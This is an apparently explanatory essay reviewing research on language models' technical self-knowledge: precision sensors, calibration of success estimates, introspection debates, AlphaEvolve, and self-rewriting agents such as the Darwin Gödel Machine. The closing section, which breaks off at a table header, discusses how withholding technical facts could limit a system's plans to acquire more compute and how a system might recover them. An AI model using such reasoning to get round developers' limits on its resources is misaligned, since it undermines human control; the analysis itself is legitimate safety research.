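In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, the Stanford researchers Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan ran two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in nine precision formats each and asked them to pick the format they were running in from a list. Unmodified Qwen3 was right in 11.5% of 1,224 trials, compared with 11.1% expected from random guessing. When it could answer in its own words, it denied having a precision.

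Yet the network did carry some information about its number format. Dai and Fan tested for this with a linear probe, which takes the numbers inside one layer, multiplies each by a fitted factor and adds them up. If the probe can tell the formats apart, the layer carries information about the format, whether or not the model can report it. The probe was almost perfectly accurate on the coarser integer formats. On the three floating-point formats, its accuracy was only 60% at the first layer and fell to chance by the middle of the network. Switching between these three changes the numbers inside the network by less than 1%, while the integer formats change them by 2% to over 100%.

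Larger models also can't reliably report whether they have been compressed. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, each in a 16-bit, an 8-bit and a 4-bit version. They asked the models whether anything was wrong with them, whether someone had compressed them, and how many bits their weights had. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit ones. Some 4-bit versions reported compression more often, but the increase varied so much with the compression method that the researchers attributed it to general damage. But a probe of the models' activations identified the right version almost 100% of the time from the first compressed layer through the middle of the network, and more than 80% of the time in the last third.

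Anosognosia is a condition in which people with brain damage don't recognise their own impairment. Some become aware of it when they watch themselves on video, so Izawa and colleagues tried the equivalent with models by showing them their own answers. This didn't help, and the answers contained little information about the version. Even a probe trained on them identified it just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

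Comparing answers worked better. After training, a model shown answers from all three versions side by side could pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. With a single answer, accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. Without something to compare its latest answer with, a model running at low precision therefore has little chance of detecting a problem, much as people who are short of sleep overlook part of their own decline.

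### A built-in sensor

Dai and Fan then gave their two models a sensor for precision. It has three parts, which they call the organ, the nerve and the cortex.

The organ uses rounding as the signal. Suppose one format can store only multiples of a quarter and another only multiples of a third. The second format leaves the value 1/3 unchanged, but the first rounds it to 1/4. A row of well-chosen values will come out slightly different in each format, and the pattern of differences identifies the format. A language model already has a place for such a row, because it looks up each token it reads in a table that holds a row of numbers for every token. Dai and Fan took a token that the model never used, filled its row with suitable values and placed it near the start of every conversation. The token is the same in every format, so the model can't learn its format from the text.

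Some of these differences are only about one part in a thousand, and the model may have to answer a question thousands of tokens later. The nerve carries the signal that far using attention, a mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones in language models. The researchers added an attention unit to the fourth layer that always attends to the special token. The unit turns the faint rounding pattern into one of nine clearly separate codes and writes that code at every later position.

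The cortex, made up of 256 new neurons in each later layer, turns the code into an answer. Dai and Fan trained only these neurons and left the model's existing weights unchanged.

In an earlier version, the cortex ignored the code and relied on accidental traces of the format elsewhere in the network, and it misreported three of the nine formats when it moved from the researchers' simulator to the real software. The researchers fixed this by feeding the network the wrong code in half of the training examples and rewarding the answer that matched the code.

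With the sensor, Qwen3 named its format correctly in 99.9% of 3,128 trials and Llama in 98.9%. The test questions came in six languages, and none had appeared in training. The models' scores on a set of mathematics problems did not change significantly.

To check that the answers came from the sensor, the researchers silenced the nerve. On 216 trials that both models had previously answered correctly, Qwen3 then got 71 right and Llama 58. When the researchers instead substituted another format's code, the models named that other format in 86–87% of trials. These figures exclude the coarsest format, where Qwen3's answers did not follow any substituted code.

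The sensor works only under the conditions it was built for. On other processors and arithmetic software, the models were right in 44–78% of trials. Izawa and colleagues trained models to report their precision without a sensor. These models reached 100% accuracy on the three versions used in training, but failed when the experimenters used another compression method or even changed one setting of the same method. Compressed 8-bit models then reported that they were running in 16 bits. The models had learned to recognise particular rounding patterns rather than compression in general.

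Dai and Fan stress that even a model with a working sensor can report only that it is running in 2-bit integers, not how many more mistakes it makes as a result. They compare the missing step to a dizzy person knowing not to drive.

The model also doesn't know how its numerical precision affects its speed. On the test machine, the software read text at 1,124 tokens per second in an 8-bit format and at 13 in a 16-bit format called bf16, which it processed one number at a time. A model could correctly report "bf16" without knowing that it would read about 86 times faster in the 8-bit format, though it could learn this from a clock.

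### Which expert handled the word?

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so only part of the network runs. The router's choices never appear in the text, which makes them another good test of technical self-knowledge.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report which of their internal experts handle a given word. (Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are.) A typical question asks which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in the previous message. The main model had 32 experts in each such layer, so a random guess would be right 3.1% of the time. Memorising which expert usually handles each word in each layer, without looking inside the network, gets 19.0%. The trained model got 70.5%.

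Training on such questions is difficult because each training step changes the network slightly, which can also change which expert handles "cat". Answers recorded last week may be wrong today, and a model that learns from them can improve only by picking up on clues in the text. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run of the network that the training step used, and gave less weight to questions that the memorising method would have got right.

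Results on the other questions varied widely. The middle column below shows how well the memorising method does.

| Question about a word in the conversation | Memorising | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 70.5% |
| Which expert held some other rank, such as third? | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| What percentage did the top expert contribute? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Which next word seemed likeliest, apart from the one that came? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
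| How uncertain was the prediction of the next word? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| At which layer did the prediction stop changing? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The first row comes from a model trained on that question alone, and the other rows come from models each trained on four related questions. The models clearly learned to report the top expert, the runner-up word and their uncertainty about the next word, but they learned almost nothing about how much the top expert contributed or when the prediction settled.

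They also failed when two experts were almost tied. A tiny rounding difference can then decide which one the router ranks first. The model usually named one of the two, but was only guessing which.

The training mostly had small effects on behaviour. The models made fewer claims that would be true only of a human, such as having a body, and were slightly better at some questions about their own hypothetical answers. Honesty and responses to harmful requests stayed broadly the same. However, the model trained on four routing questions became clearly worse at mathematics, falling from 88.8% to 77.8% on a standard test. Geiping thinks better training settings would fix such losses.

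### Nine contracts for a dollar each

To decide whether to start a job, a planner needs to know how likely it is to finish. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this kind of functional knowledge in three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have each had several successors since.

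In the first experiment, models read 1,140 short programming tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average, but most tended to give higher estimates to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. Larger and newer models weren't generally less overconfident or better at telling the two kinds of task apart, except within the Claude family.

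In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts, one after another. Each paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether it had won or lost. All of this stayed in the conversation, and the instructions told the model to use its record when considering the next contract. They also warned that some contracts were very hard.

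The researchers collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit them. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and the experiment used every pattern once. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, although a single sequence could contain anywhere from zero to nine solvable ones. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and neither does declining every contract. A model that always predicted correctly whether it would succeed would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per sequence.

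GPT 4.1 hardly lowered its estimates after repeated failures. It kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also learned to earn much more. But every model remained overconfident, and their average estimates were still above 50% on the ninth contract.

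Sonnet 3.5 made this money without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. Suppose, for example, that a model puts its chance of success at 90% on one contract and 75% on another, and can solve only the first. Both estimates are above 50%, so it accepts both and makes nothing. If experience leads it to lower both estimates by 30 points, to 60% and 45%, it accepts only the first and earns $1. It still ranks the contracts in the same order, but the 50% cutoff now falls between its two estimates.

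### Did the choices fit the estimates?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions were related to its stated estimates by looking for a threshold, such as 70%, above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They let the threshold vary with how much the model had won or lost so far. Nearly all decisions were on the expected side of the threshold.

The thresholds also reveal how much a model dislikes losing. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, which gives

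*p* × *u(w + 1)* + (1 − *p*) × *u(w − 1)* = *u(w)*

Here *p* is the threshold, *w* is the profit so far and *u(w)* is the value that the model's choices imply for that profit. Suppose the threshold is 70% when the profit is 0. If we set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is about −2.3, which means that losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as winning one.

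Every model was risk-averse in this way, and its choices implied a preference for more profit. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the models' own estimates. The models lost money because those estimates were too high. Their caution presumably reduced the losses, since a model that accepts a contract only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success will turn down some of the contracts it has overrated.

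In this test, the models wrote the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, so the estimate may have guided the decision only because it was already written down. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring confidence and decisions in separate phases. For Gemma 3 27B, confidence in the first phase predicted which of 1,000 questions the model would decline to answer in the second. At a confidence of 38.6%, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. This is better evidence that a model's functional estimate affects what it does even when it isn't asked to state the estimate first.

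### Predictions during a long task

The third experiment is the closest to a decision about compute. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) for each repair. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. A system needs this kind of estimate to decide whether to keep going, ask for more time or give up.

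For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the models got to know the task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which was reasonable, but it also rose, more slowly, on the tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. A system that used such estimates to decide when to ask for another hour would often ask for time on a run that was going to fail anyway.

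All three experiments measured the chance of success with a fixed amount of effort. They don't show whether a model knows how much more it would solve with twice the time, which is what mattered in the four-hour example. The contracts are more like the choice between doing a batch and handing it to a human expert, where overconfidence did harm.

### Are the models of 2026 any better?

*Blind Spots* (2026) repeated the simplest of these tests with newer models, which read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of success before attempting them. Every model was again overconfident. On the easier of two task sets, average estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

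The Brier score is a better measure of how useful the estimates were. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 did a little better, scoring 0.21. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so a planner would have done better to ignore their estimates and assume even odds.

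GLM-5.2 was the largest of the three and the least overconfident, which fits the trend within the Claude family. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better calibrated.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, mostly from 2025, with 36 high-school students, PhD students and engineers. People are not perfectly calibrated, but most models scored well below the human groups on metacognition, which includes matching confidence to accuracy, and on self-awareness, which includes knowing which questions one can answer. The best model's overall score of 66.8 was almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, but the overall score combines very different abilities, including knowledge of social customs.

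### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything like privileged access, which is what philosophers call the special way a person knows their own mind. For example, you can know that you are hungry before anyone else notices. A model that knows it is bad at long multiplication may not be using privileged access, because it could have learned this from seeing its answers marked wrong, and anyone who saw the same marks would know it too.

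In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised an influential test. They asked models about answers the models hadn't given yet, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to complete "Early in 1931, the". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on many such questions about itself, and GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama's self-knowledge came only from the examples, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did. Instead, Llama predicted itself more accurately, with an advantage of 17%.

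When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed as well. But this ability was limited. Before any training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself only from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models were also poor at predicting longer outputs, such as stories.

One possible explanation is that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the second letter. This would be a kind of privileged access, but it wouldn't help much with planning compute. A model can rehearse a one-word answer with almost no compute, but rehearsing a four-hour job takes about four hours. To decide whether the job is worth starting, the model needs a way to predict the result with less compute, such as a record of similar jobs.

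Critics argue that many apparent cases of introspection require no inside knowledge. For example, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reported that after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The paper uses a deliberately "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. A wild sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a different model can infer the temperature from the same sentence just as well.

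*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets a higher standard, under which a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Correctly reporting its own temperature doesn't by itself show that a model meets this standard.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), the most detailed criticism so far, re-examines several well-known experiments. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activations as it read them. After seeing some examples, the model sorted new sentences correctly, which suggested that it could observe its own internal state. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the words did just as well. When they made the grouping arbitrary, so that the meaning of a sentence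 no longer indicated its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always naming the larger group.

Singh and colleagues also examined a result from Jack Lindsey at the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey had added the internal pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, directly to the activity inside Claude models, and in some trials the models detected and named the concept. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on open models but added trials in which they did not alter the network's activity directly and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as interference with their thoughts. The models seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell where it came from. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude model, which was not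 available outside Anthropic, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, based on new tests meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer. Performance varies a lot with the model and the task. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results "mixed". It contrasts the positive result of Binder and colleagues with a grammar experiment in which models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

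Part of the disagreement is about untrained models. Once engineers have modified a model, it can clearly report things that a reader of the conversation couldn't know. For example, the model with the precision sensor can tell formats apart even when its original weights and the wording of the question are the same in each.

A planner mostly needs accurate estimates, wherever they come from. The company with the delivery vans could keep records of past runs and give them to its routing program, which would then have an accurate functional self-model without any introspection. Privileged access would matter more for a new kind of job, for which no records exist.

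### Does technical knowledge improve the estimates?

In the contract experiment, the models acted on their estimates of success, so errors in those estimates cost them money. Knowing about a number format or an expert would have helped only if it had improved the estimates. Suppose a model solves 20% of a certain kind of task in a 2-bit format and 60% in a 16-bit one. Knowing that it is running in the 2-bit format is useful if it also knows these two figures. If it already knows that it is solving 20%, knowing the format doesn't help it decide about the next contract, though it might suggest a remedy.

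Geiping's behavioural tests offer some indirect evidence. They measured confidence on trivia questions before and after the models learned to report their internal states. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.9 percentage points in the original model, 23.0 in the model that learned about routing, 18.1 in the one that learned about its next-word predictions and 19.7 in the one that learned all twelve question types. It rose to 65.0 points in a fourth trained model, which learned to report what each layer would have predicted. All four trained models became worse at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, though the change was small for the routing model.

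These results give no sign that technical self-knowledge makes a model better calibrated. They are a weak test, though, because there is little reason to expect that knowing which expert handled "cat" would help a model judge a trivia answer. Uncertainty about the next word seems more relevant. The model that learned to report it had a slightly smaller gap, but the difference was under two points and could easily be due to chance.

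None of these experiments tests whether technical self-knowledge leads to better plans about compute. Researchers could test this by combining two of them, offering contracts to a model with Dai and Fan's sensor while running it in randomly chosen formats, and letting it pay a fee to do a task in a finer format. If the sensor helped, the model would earn more with it on than off. In further trials, researchers could turn the sensor off and tell the model only its success rates with and without the finer format. If it earned just as much that way, it would not have needed to know which format it was running in.

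## Which plans about compute do need technical detail?

Plans to change a system's code, the format of its weights or the chips it runs on need technical detail, because they can fail outright if someone gets a technical fact wrong. For example, a model that needs 140 GB of memory won't start on a processor that has 80 GB. A request for another hour of machine time changes only how long the system runs, so it makes sense even if neither the system nor its operator knows how the system works.

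Such a plan requires technical facts, but they can come from a file, a test or an engineer rather than from the system's own knowledge.

### How many processors does a model need?

Suppose an operator asks a language model with 70 billion weights to work out how many processors it needs, and whether it could run on fewer. Each processor has 80 GB of memory. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights take up

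memory in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, which needs at least two processors. At 4 bits it takes up 35 GB, which fits on one.

The model also needs memory for each conversation, because it stores intermediate results for every token instead of recomputing them. Suppose this takes 2.5 GB per conversation and other software uses no memory.

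| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Processors | Memory left | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 2 | 20 GB | 8 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 1 | 10 GB | 4 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 45 GB | 18 |

This plan uses the number of weights, their format, the processor's memory and the memory each conversation needs. The facts about the model form a mechanistic self-model, but a very coarse one, because the calculation doesn't involve any circuit or the value of any weight. An engineer could do the same calculation for another company's model.

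The plan can still work if these facts are somewhat wrong. If we count only the weights, any model with more than 40 billion and at most 80 billion weights needs two processors at 16 bits. A mistake about precision is more serious, because a model that mistook its 16-bit weights for 4-bit ones would plan for one processor and then fail to load. Unmodified models are poor at reporting their own precision, so the planner should get this fact from somewhere else.

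This information is usually easy to find. A model's settings file normally lists its format, and the size of the weights file gives the 140 GB without requiring the number of weights or the format. The system could also try to start a copy on one processor and see whether it runs out of memory, or the operator could ask an engineer. Because there are several sources, keeping one of them secret may not block the plan.

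The memory calculation shows that the 4-bit version would fit, but not whether it is worth using. The operator in the four-hour example paid $25 an hour for the machine and earned $10 for each right answer. If that machine has two processors at $12.50 an hour each, using only one saves $50 over four hours, the value of five right answers. If the 4-bit version is just as fast, the operator should switch if it gets fewer than five extra questions wrong per batch. The system can estimate the number of extra errors by running both versions on the same practice questions, so the final choice depends on functional self-knowledge.

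### How AlphaEvolve saved computing time at Google

Another way to get more work out of the same processors is to improve the code that runs on them. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this by trial and error. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes, and ordinary software runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a database and serve as examples for later proposals.

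One of its tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Google uses this kernel to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, when training Gemini. A large matrix doesn't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip's memory, the shapes its multiplication unit handles best, the requirements of neighbouring operations and the quirks of the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip.

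AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that would choose the tile size for a matrix of any shape. It timed candidate rules on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, using half of a set of shapes from real use. The researchers tested the resulting rule on the other half. With this rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one human experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures suggest that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

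It is less clear how much technical detail about the chips AlphaEvolve needed. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it found the tiling rule just from measured running times, without being given any hardware details. Running times can replace a lot of technical knowledge because they already reflect the chip's memory and the compiler's quirks. But the Gemini models were presumably trained on a lot of text about chips, so they may have learned many details that AlphaEvolve wasn't given.

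Information in the prompt can also help. AlphaEvolve's results on two mathematical tasks got worse when researchers removed the background on the problem from its prompts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a setup for later work on encryption code in which a human programmer starts with instructions based on expert advice.

AlphaEvolve's improvement to job scheduling needed far less technical detail. Google's scheduler, Borg, decides which machine should run each job. It can waste capacity by filling a machine's memory while most of its processor time is still free, since no other job then fits. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring a machine:

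score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor time that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would use half of each on machine A, but a fifth of the free processor time and four fifths of the free memory on machine B. Machine A scores −3 and machine B scores −5.25, so A is the better choice. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet. It uses four numbers about jobs and machines, none of which describes how a chip works.

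AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel for graphics processors by 32%, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit design for a future TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It had also doubled the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna.

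Other systems have since produced similar gains. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with compiler feedback to reduce the need for human TPU experts. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that on eight kernels from real use, MaxKernel's versions ran on average 2.32 times as fast as human-written ones. On 50 test tasks, the figure was 1.58. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reported speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. It too relied on running and measuring many versions.

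These projects needed facts about code and chips, whether from the models' training, experts or measurements, but they didn't need self-location. The white paper describes the tiling work as a case of Gemini optimising its own training, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also notes that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it is built on. But AlphaEvolve only has to improve the score of the program it is given, whether that program trains Gemini or Klarna's model. The Gemini models that proposed the changes didn't train any faster as a result, because their own training was already over.

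### A machine that must prove each change useful

A system that rewrites its own code seems to need much more self-knowledge. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most demanding design, the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is useful.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which does the ordinary work, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial program, the environment, the rewards and costs, the goal, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom states that the counter holding the address of the next instruction goes up by one at each step, unless it is full or a particular bit signals a jump. The machine's self-model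 is therefore detailed down to single bits at single moments.

Before each rewrite, the machine must prove that switching to the new program now has a higher expected value than carrying on with the old one. Carrying on includes searching for better rewrites, so the comparison covers every alternative the machine might find later. If the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes this test is therefore better than waiting for another.

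The proof only has to establish which choice has the higher value, not the exact value of either. For example, suppose a change would double the speed of one of the machine's routines and take only a moment to make. It may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating how much the machine will gain over its lifetime.

The drawback is that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is one. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Other true statements may have proofs that take too long to find. It is also hard to write down axioms about a language model. For example, a tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's model was trained.

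### Testing changes instead of proving them

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. It uses that agent's test logs to propose a new feature, which the agent then adds to its own code. The new version first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the best versions went on to another 140. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. This was useful, because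 two ancestors of the best agent in that experiment had scored worse than their parents.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the success rate on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace exact pieces of text, and they made several attempts at a task before using a model to choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. The system also did worse without the archive.

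All these changes were to the Python code, and the language model's weights stayed the same. When the researchers put other models into the finished agent, it still did better than the original agent with the same model. From the original code to the improved code, the success rate rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. This is good evidence that the improvements didn't depend on the circuits of one particular model.

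The agent needed technical knowledge of its own code, since it could hardly improve its editing tool without reading its code. But its instructions included the location of the files to edit, so it didn't need to work out which code was its own, and a programmer could have carried out the same instructions.

Several related systems go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

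### Can a program contain its own description?

Jiang Zhang and colleagues doubt that systems like these can keep improving on their own. They point out that when language models criticise and revise their own work, the gains usually stop after a few rounds, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on tests that people wrote. They conjecture that lasting self-improvement without human help requires a system to simulate and evaluate its own operation, using an adequate description of itself.

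This seems to lead to an infinite regress. A complete description of a system would have to include the description, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on. But an instruction can avoid this by using the same text twice:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The same trick works in the programming language Python, where this program prints itself:

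`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template in which `%r` marks a gap. The last command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result.

Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, now called the recursion theorem. For any computable rule *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), the program that the rule makes from it. For instance, if the rule turns any program into one that prints the original program's length, the theorem guarantees that some program prints its own length. More generally, we can write a program as if it already had its own complete text to work with. This is also why the Gödel machine can have axioms about its entire initial code without circularity.

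The theorem doesn't show that any language model has a complete self-description, or that a program needs one to improve.

### Why a full description doesn't give quick predictions

A program that has its own complete text can predict what it will do by simulating itself, but the simulation generally takes at least as long as the real run. Zhang and colleagues also have to limit the simulation to a fixed number of steps, since it might otherwise never end.

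No method can reliably predict every program's answer before the program gives it. Suppose a method could tell from any program's text whether the program would answer yes or no. By the recursion theorem, we could write a program that applies the method to its own text and then gives the opposite answer, so the method would be wrong about this program.

Some programs have shortcuts, meaning that their output can be found faster than by running them. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes a million steps, but multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result gives the same answer. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes, but not always, the fastest way to find its output, so the Gödel machine can observe its own memory and use what it finds as a step in a proof.

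It is also impossible to decide in general whether a rewrite is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can always tell from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only what a program does in a limited number of steps. Schmidhuber argues that such results matter little to a machine with a limited lifetime, because they concern infinitely many possible cases.

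A system deciding whether to start a long job may therefore get more help from a record of similar jobs than from a complete self-description.

### Could a model memorise its own weights?

Another problem is that a language model's weights are probably too large for it to remember. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and measured how much they could store. They used random data, which has no patterns to learn, to separate memorising from learning general patterns. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which used made-up facts.

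At 3.6 bits per weight, our 70-billion-weight model could memorise 31.5 GB, less than a quarter of the 140 GB its weights take up at 16 bits each. At 2 bits per weight, it could memorise 17.5 GB, an eighth of the 140 GB. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so these figures assume that the pattern continues for much larger models.

A less exact description might be enough. A 4-bit copy of the model's weights takes up 35 GB, only slightly more than the higher estimate of what the model can memorise, but storing nearly all of that copy would leave almost no room for other knowledge. Memorising the weights would also change them, so the description would be out of date unless training happened to produce weights that encode their own description.

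The training program, the data and the random numbers used in training could also serve as a description of the weights, since in principle they would be enough to reproduce the weights exactly. But the data might take up a lot of space too, and recovering the weights would mean repeating the whole training run.

A system doesn't have to remember its weights to use them, though, because they are normally stored in a file. The file is too long to read as text. Even if each weight took only one token, a model that can read a million tokens at once would see only 1/70,000 of it. But a short program can copy the file to another machine, or convert it to 4 bits by applying the same rule to each block of numbers. The planner needs to know where the file is and what the program does, but it doesn't need to look at the weights.

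### Does lasting self-improvement require a self-description?

Zhang and colleagues prove that a system that can change any part of its own program in any way needs an internal description of itself. The proof has two main assumptions. The first is that the system gets none of its code from outside, so it has to produce any description of itself internally. The second is that the system works out each change itself, instead of changing at random or leaving the edits to someone else.

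The first assumption excludes most practical cases. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system doesn't need an internal description if its surroundings supply its code, but argue that such a system isn't fully autonomous. An agent that can open its own files on disk would fall under this exception, even if no human helped it. Reading a file doesn't seem to make the agent's self-improvement less lasting.

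The argument that a self-description is necessary also has a weak step, because it assumes that every change means writing out a new program from beginning to end. Zhang and colleagues reason that a system able to make any change could also make an empty one, which would require writing out its whole program unaltered, so it must be able to produce its complete text. But a computer can also change one number in a file without reading or rewriting the rest, and for that it needs only the number's location.

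There is real evidence that self-improvement stalls, but the stalling may have causes other than a poor self-model. A model that can't reliably tell whether an answer is right won't improve much by checking its own work, however well it knows its weights. Zhang and colleagues also mention model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text from earlier models. They say this would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

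Their conjecture is more plausible as a claim about functional knowledge. They write that current systems lack a faithful model of how they process inputs, make errors and respond to changes in themselves. A system with such a model could rule out many bad changes without testing them, which would have shortened the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run. They also discuss whether a simplified model with the right level of detail would be enough, although a system that relied on one might overlook whatever that model left out.

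AI developers already improve their models without anyone knowing what most of the weights do. They change the training code, the data or the chips, then train a new model and test it. A system that took over this work would need a lot of technical knowledge about all three, but it wouldn't need to read the old model's weights.

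## What does withholding technical details from a system prevent?

Developers could try to stop a system from planning for more compute by keeping technical facts about the system out of its training data, its instructions and the files it can read. Withholding these facts can seriously hinder plans to change the system's code, number format or chips. It does much less to hinder a plan to run for longer, because that plan requires hardly any technical facts.

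### Six kinds of fact a developer could hide

| Hidden fact | Plans that fail without it | How the system could recover it | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
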